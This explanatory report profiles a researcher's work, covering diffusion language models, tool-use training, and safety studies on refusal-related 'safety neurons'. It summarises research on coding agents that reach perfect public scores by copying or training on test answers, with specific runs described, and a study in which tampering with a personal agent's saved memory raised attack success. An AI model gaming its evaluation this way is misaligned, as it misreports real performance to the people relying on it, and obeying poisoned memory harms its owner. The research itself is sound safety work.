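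The main dispute is about the cause. An autoregressive model that rereads a small amount of text starts to memorise it, which developers can discourage with methods known as regularisation. These include dropout, which Noisy Student also used, and weight decay, which keeps pulling the model's weights towards zero. Ni and colleagues tried dropout and, separately, masking some of the autoregressive model's input. Both helped, but neither closed the gap, so they concluded that diffusion has further advantages.

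Gao, Luo and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025). They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six tests. The diffusion model scored 48.08% and the plain autoregressive model 46.83%. Masking the autoregressive model's input raised its score to 47.98%, almost level with diffusion. Stronger weight decay raised the score to 49.95%, and a little dropout in one type of layer raised it to 51.30%.

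Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found much the same with weight decay. They measured the error of 257-million-parameter models in predicting new text, so lower figures are better. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, which they say Ni and colleagues also used, the diffusion model scored 3.60 and the autoregressive model 3.88. With much stronger weight decay, the diffusion model scored 3.48 and the autoregressive model 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper limit on the model's true value, so the two were about equal. Adding masking to a well-regularised autoregressive model still helped about as much as having 1.3 times the text.

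Much of the threefold advantage therefore probably came from autoregressive models that were poorly set up for training repeatedly on the same data. Some of it may remain at larger sizes. Neither Gao nor Xu compared the two kinds of model above 0.7 billion parameters, and in Ni's experiments diffusion models did better as they grew.

Diffusion language models may also need less training computation than researchers thought. A widely quoted estimate is that they need 16 times as much as autoregressive models to predict text equally well. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models and lowered this ratio to 12.8 by scoring a diffusion model in the order in which it fills in the words. Newer designs lowered the ratio to 3.0. The design that needs the least computation writes blocks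 of four tokens from left to right and uses diffusion only inside each block, so much of the reduction comes from making diffusion models more like autoregressive ones.

### Tools and long documents

The lab also features *MCPMark* (2025), a benchmark that tests models on multi-step tasks using the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, succeeded in 42% of attempts at the tasks for one of the programs the benchmark covers.

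*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) teaches models to use a search engine by putting worked examples in the prompt and gradually removing them during training. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 49.1% on five sets of questions, compared with 41.8% for the best earlier method. Yiran Zhao, one of the two first authors, had by then moved to Salesforce AI Research.

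In *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) rewarded models for finding the right passages in a long document as well as for answering correctly, and raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on one test from 73.2 to 88.9. Without the extra reward, a model gets little reward for finding one useful passage unless it also finds the others it needs. The paper lists a second affiliation for Shieh, with an organisation called absolute AI.

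### Honours, service and teaching

SynthRL received a Best Paper Honorable Mention at DataWorld, a workshop at the ICML 2025 conference, according to JohnAILab, another name for TRAIL. Two of the group's other papers were spotlights in 2025, a distinction for a small share of accepted papers. MixEval-X, a benchmark for models that handle several kinds of media, was a spotlight at ICLR, and a paper on a method for speeding up work with long documents was a spotlight at ICML. A paper on improving prompts was chosen for an oral presentation at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing.

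These honours went to papers with several authors. The National University of Singapore lists no personal awards for Shieh. He is also an area chair and teaches three courses: LLM Reasoning Agents, Neural Networks and Deep Learning II, and Deep Learning with Language Applications.

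## What has his research found about AI safety, and what has he said about it?

Shieh's main paper on AI safety is about how language models refuse harmful requests. Developers train models to decline such requests while staying useful, a process called safety alignment, but later training for an unrelated purpose can undo it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, looked for the weights that a model relies on to handle harmful requests, so that developers could strengthen those and leave the rest alone. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference. Yiran Zhao, an affiliated member of TRAIL, is the first of its six authors and Shieh is the last. Both are corresponding authors.

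### Safety neurons

Zhao and colleagues define a neuron as a single row or column in one of the large tables of numbers that hold a language model's weights. To find the neurons that matter for safety, they gave a model a set of harmful requests and calculated how much setting each neuron to zero would change the model's internal processing of each request. They count a neuron as a safety neuron if the change is above a fixed threshold for every request. Testing the neurons one at a time would take far too long, so the team worked out how to calculate many of the effects at once.

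Requiring an effect on every request excludes neurons that matter only for one topic, such as fraud. It doesn't exclude neurons that the model needs for any text, because the set contains no harmless requests. As a check, the team switched off the safety neurons. The models then refused far less often but kept most of their general ability, whereas switching off random neurons changed little.

The team then used these neurons to make models safer. Ordinary training adjusts all of a model's weights slightly to make the desired answer more likely. Safety Neuron Tuning, or SN-Tune, adjusts only the weights in the safety neurons. The team trained the model on 50 documents in which a model refuses to answer a harmful question. It made one pass through them, which took two to four minutes.

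The table shows results for three models that already had some training in following instructions. The attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which a model carries out a harmful request it should decline, averaged over plain requests and three kinds of automated attack. General ability is average accuracy on MMLU, GSM8K and the science questions in ARC-Challenge.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | General ability before | General ability after |
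|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruction | 65.5% | 2.0% | 67.4% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 70.8% | 4.5% | 58.3% | 59.0% |
| Vicuna-13B-v1.5 | 93.5% | 3.0% | 48.8% | 50.7% |

The paper gives Llama 3's general ability after tuning as 68.4%, but the average of the three underlying scores is 70.6%. Most of the increase over the untuned model came from GSM8K, a math test, where the score rose from 63.2% to 69.6%. Training on fifty refusals is very unlikely to have improved the model's arithmetic. In another of the paper's experiments, the untuned model scored 75.9% on GSM8K, so the score depends heavily on the test conditions. It is safer to conclude that SN-Tune did not harm general ability than that it improved it.

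The team compared SN-Tune with circuit breakers, an existing defence that interrupts a model when it starts to produce harmful output. On the same three models, circuit breakers reduced the attack success rate to between 3.0% and 10.0%, so SN-Tune was only a little safer. But SN-Tune needed much less training time and data than circuit breakers, which took 23 to 43 minutes to train and needed about 4,000 safety documents. The difference in safety was much larger on base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions or refuse. Attacks on three of these models succeeded almost every time. SN-Tune lowered the success rate to between 5.3% and 13.8%, while circuit breakers left it at about 90%.

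These figures have several limitations. The team counted successful attacks with a program that looks for harmful keywords in the output, and a broken model that writes nonsense can pass that test. When the team trained one model on the documents ten times instead of once, its attack success rate and its general ability both fell to zero. The ability tests also don't measure whether a tuned model starts refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The models are small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and old, dating from 2023 and 2024.

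### Keeping a model safe through later training

Companies often train a finished model further for their own purposes. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama2-7B-Chat on GSM8K's maths problems, which have nothing to do with harm, its attack success rate rose from 0% to 41%. They explain the rise by suggesting that some safety neurons are also foundation neurons, which the model uses for text of every kind, so maths training that changes the foundation neurons also damages the model's refusals.

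They found the foundation neurons by running the same search on Wikipedia text. A variant of their method, RSN-Tune (R for "robust"), strengthens only the safety neurons that are not also foundation neurons. The next table gives attack success rates before and after the maths training.

| Model | Before maths training | After, with no extra safety training | After, with SN-Tune first | After, with RSN-Tune first |
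|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 0% | 41% | 38% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 36% | 79% | 72% | 41% |

SN-Tune gave little protection. RSN-Tune kept Mistral about as safe as it had been, and both models learned about as much maths as they would have without it. But Llama 2 still went from answering none of the harmful requests to answering a quarter of them. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of safety neurons that don't overlap with the foundation. A company that used RSN-Tune would therefore still have to retest its model after any further training.

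### Disagreement over the neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University doubt that this kind of search finds the right neurons. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, they compared a model before and after safety training. They recorded neuron activity while both versions wrote answers and picked out the neurons whose activity differed most. To test the choice, they had the earlier version write an answer and, at each word, replaced the activity of the chosen neurons with that of the safety-trained version. Doing this for a small share of the neurons gave the earlier version about 90% of the benefit of safety training, while random neurons had no such effect.

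In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues report that neurons identified by switching neurons off, including the ones Zhao and colleagues found, were not effective in this verification.

The two tests measure different things, which may explain part of the conflict. Switching a neuron off shows whether a model needs it to refuse, while copying its activity into an unsafe model shows whether that activity is enough to produce refusals. A neuron that helps a model recognise a dangerous request could pass the first test and fail the second if the unsafe model also recognises the request but answers anyway. The teams also define neurons differently. Chen's neurons are units in one part of each layer, while Zhao's are rows and columns from all of the layer's main weight tables.

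SN-Tune lowered the attack success rates even if the criticism is right, but the explanation would then be in doubt. Zhao and colleagues compared SN-Tune mainly with circuit breakers. A more direct test would be to train an equal number of randomly chosen neurons on the same 50 refusals. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from making small changes to a few weights, and the choice of weights would matter little.

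*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) points out that setting neurons to zero also has a general weakness. If a neuron's activity normally stays between 4 and 6, the rest of the model has never had to handle a zero from it, and the resulting disruption may have nothing to do with safety. The paper instead replaces each neuron's activity with its average over harmless requests and compares the effect with that of 300 control neurons.

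A model also may not have a fixed set of safety weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, found that current methods pick out different weights depending on the set of harmful requests used. The selections differed even more when the team refined them with harmless requests. RSN-Tune relies on a similar step when it sets the foundation neurons aside, so it could have the same problem.

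Zhao and colleagues also searched for safety neurons in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese and found mostly different ones for each language. This would help explain why a model with safety training in English may still answer harmful requests in Thai. *Who Transfers Safety?*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports a very small set of neurons that control refusals across languages. The two findings are compatible because Zhao's sets overlapped a little, but the later one suggests that safety training could carry over between languages if it concentrated on the shared neurons. Another later study, *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks*, found that some neurons limit safety improvements when developers train neurons indiscriminately. This supports training only selected neurons, though the best way to find them remains unsettled.

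### Cheating on a visible score

A model can also go wrong on a harmless task if there is an easy way to look successful. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, April 2026) examines this in coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs over many steps. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz led the work. Shieh is the eighth of eleven authors, and his student Xiangyan Liu is the only other one from NUS.

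People increasingly ask such an agent to build a prediction program and then check only the program's score on a test file. If the file also contains the correct answers and the agent can open it, the agent can use them to raise the score without making the program any better at cases it has not seen. The team calls this public score exploitation.

In the first experiment, the agent had to predict a person's income group from census details such as age, education and occupation. It received 600 records for training and 200 public test records, all with their answers. The team kept another 200 records hidden. After each attempt, a simulated user reported the agent's accuracy on the public records and asked for a higher score. The team ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded, five times each, for up to ten rounds per run.

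In all ten runs, the public score reached 100%, while accuracy on the hidden records stayed near 81%. GPT-5.4 usually took the shortcut in the first or second round, while Claude Opus 4.6 tended to make a few honest attempts first. One of GPT-5.4's programs trained a good model, then checked whether the test file had a column of answers and, if so, submitted that column as its predictions.

The simulated user asked for 95% accuracy, far more than the programs achieved on the hidden records, so the agents may have had no honest way to reach that target. The instructions also stated that the test file contained the answers, and didn't forbid the agents to use it.

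The team then built AgentPressureBench, a benchmark of 34 tasks adapted mostly from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The tasks include predicting house prices, grading essays and identifying dog breeds. Each of 13 agents ran every task three times, with up to 30 rounds per run. Of the 1,326 runs, 403 (about 30%) were exploitative. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but 403 fits the paper's breakdown by model family.) Exploitation occurred on all 34 tasks, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B was the only agent with no exploitative runs.

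GPT models exploited the answers in 61.0% of their runs and Claude models in 27.3%. GPT models nearly always copied the answers, while Claude models more often added them to the training data, which is less blatant but still makes the public score meaningless.

Language models judged the rounds because there were far too many for people to read. GPT-5 mini screened every round, and GPT-5.4 then examined the ones it had flagged. To check the results, four people labelled a random sample of 214 rounds, and GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority on 197 of them (92.1%). It missed 15 cases of exploitation and raised two false alarms, so the true number of exploitative runs is probably somewhat higher than 403. The human check is more important than usual because GPT-5.4 was also one of the agents being tested.

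### Capability, pressure and instructions

More capable agents exploited the answers more often. The team ranked the agents on each task by their best hidden score, averaged the ranks over all the tasks, and compared the result with how often each agent exploited the answers. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.77 after five rounds, its highest value, and 0.72 after all 30.

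This doesn't prove that capability is the cause, because the study tested only 13 agents from four families. The Llama models and DeepSeek R1, which rarely exploited, are older than the others and were trained differently. The ranking also depends on when runs stopped. A run ended as soon as the public score was perfect, so an agent that cheated early had little time to improve its hidden score. GPT-5.4 exploited in 97.1% of its runs but ranked only slightly above the middle in capability.

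The tone of the simulated user also mattered. The team tested four agents on three of the tasks, for 12 runs per tone.

| Tone of the user | Runs with exploitation by round 5 | Average round of first exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle ("Nice improvement") | 3 of 12 | 19.67 |
| Firm ("Better, but keep going") | 7 of 12 | 8.17 |
| Demanding ("This still is not enough!!!") | 9 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Abusive, with swearing | 5 of 12 | 12.17 |

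Exploitation came much earlier with a demanding user than with a gentle one, and with an abusive user it came somewhere in between. The main experiment used the demanding tone, so a patient user would probably see less exploitation than the headline 30%, or at least see it later.

Clear instructions had the largest effect. With the ordinary prompt, all 12 runs in a similar test were exploitative. A reminder to treat the answers as part of a held-out test reduced this to nine. When the prompt forbade using the answers for training, tuning or prediction, only one run was exploitative.

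Two runs show why the wording matters. In a task on locating characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 read the milder reminder, concluded that it shouldn't train on the answers, and then copied them into its submission. Its public score was a perfect 1.00, but it scored 0.01 on the hidden pages. In a Russian text task with the explicit ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 first proposed the shortcut, then reread the instructions and dropped it. Its hidden score was 0.97, the same as when it had cheated.

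Much of the exploitation therefore seems to happen because agents treat a high score as the whole assignment unless told otherwise. This makes it easy to reduce in this setting, but only if the user thinks of the shortcut in advance. Removing the answers from the agent's folder would be more reliable.

### Personal agents and red-teaming

Shieh and Liu also contributed to *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenClaw, a popular personal agent that runs on its owner's computer and can handle email, payments and files. The team tested it in April 2026 with four language models, using their own accounts. Tampering with the information the agent keeps between sessions raised the average attack success rate from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant, but its attack success rate still more than tripled. As one defence, the team instructed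 the agent to protect its saved files and wait for the owner's approval before changing them. This cut malicious changes from 87.0% to 5.0% on average, but it also cut legitimate updates from 100% to 13.2% or less, depending on the model. Some of those updates might have gone through later with the owner's approval, but an agent that has to ask each time is much less convenient.

In 2024 Shieh also co-wrote papers on red-teaming, which means testing a model's safeguards by trying to make them fail.

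### His own position

Chen and colleagues recommend using coding agents more carefully and explicitly forbidding shortcuts. Wang and colleagues recommend protections outside the language model, such as isolating the programs that an agent runs. Shieh had between five and thirteen co-authors on each paper, and this practical advice doesn't show what he personally thinks about how dangerous AI could become or how governments should regulate it. His university profiles don't clarify his views either, since they don't list safety as a separate research interest.
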